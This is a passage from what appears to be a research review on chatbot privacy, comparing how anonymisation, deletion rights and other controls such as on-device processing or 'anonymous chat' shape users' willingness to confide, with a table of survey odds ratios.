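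This contrasts with Tran and colleagues' survey, in which anonymisation barely changed how people judged the sharing of existing chats. A name may matter more to people who haven't started talking yet. But joining a study is optional, so people who refuse may lose little. The description of full anonymisation also promised people that nobody could trace the conversation back to them. Pham and colleagues' results suggest this is hard to guarantee. Partial anonymisation, in which some details might still reveal a person's identity, is closer to what a credential can offer, and it reassured people less.

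Evidence on deletion is less encouraging. In *Tearing the Veil of Privacy Law*, Hermstrüwer and Dickert (2013) used dictator games, in which one player decides how to divide money with another who has no say. People followed social norms more closely when they merely had the option to consent to the publication of personal information in return for money. A right to delete the information later did not reduce this chilling effect, and the 2017 version, *Sharing is Daring*, reports the same finding. In a separate summary, *Brave new privacy*, Hermstrüwer (2013) writes that few people use such a right unless nudged.

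Deletion may help more with a chatbot, because the user can remove a question before anyone else has seen it. Users say they value being able to do this. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support how security and privacy controls would affect them. Each person rated four of nine controls. The table compares other controls' odds of a more favourable rating with the odds for deleting a conversation.

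| Control | Willing to use the chatbot | Feel protected |
|---|---|---|
| Delete account and data | 1.07* | 1.11* |
| "Anonymous chat" (not saved in the account history) | 0.71* | 0.62 |
| Use without logging in | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Control over sharing | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Switch memory off | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Extra identity check at login | 0.40 | 1.05* |
| Opt out of training | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Processing on the user's own device | 0.25 | 0.35 |

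*No statistically significant difference from deleting a conversation.

A figure below 1 means that people rated the control less favourably than deletion, not that they would prefer to have no control. The order still shows how far perceived protection can differ from real protection. Processing on the user's own device can keep a question away from the company entirely, yet it came last for willingness. Some participants thought it was about speed or continuing a chat on another device. "Anonymous chat" did much better, although it only keeps a conversation out of the account history and the provider may still know who is asking.

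People also disagreed about what would protect them. Some (121 participants) thought a login would keep other people out, including a partner or relative with access to their phone, while 110 took safety to mean that nobody could identify them. One feared that honesty about mental health could end with "the police showing up at your house". People expected the chatbot to be least helpful without a login, partly because it wouldn't know them. In the decision rule, anonymity may lower both the perceived risk, p, and the benefit of asking, B.

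About a third of the participants said privacy controls would help them be more honest, which fits Cox and colleagues' finding that some people felt more comfortable with a chatbot that promised to forget. But about a third of the participants doubted the controls would work as promised, and 40 people expressed both views. Kwesi and colleagues recommend describing what a control achieves, such as "your conversations never leave your device", and showing users what remains after they delete something.

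Clearer wording may not be enough, since promises about data use and deletion made no significant difference in Lin and colleagues' experiment. People might find an anonymous credential less alarming if they had already collected tokens from a bank they trusted, because they would then never have to show the chatbot a document.

Trusting a service's privacy claims too much is also risky. A woman who takes "anonymous chat" literally might describe her miscarriage in detail from an account that the service can match to her passport.
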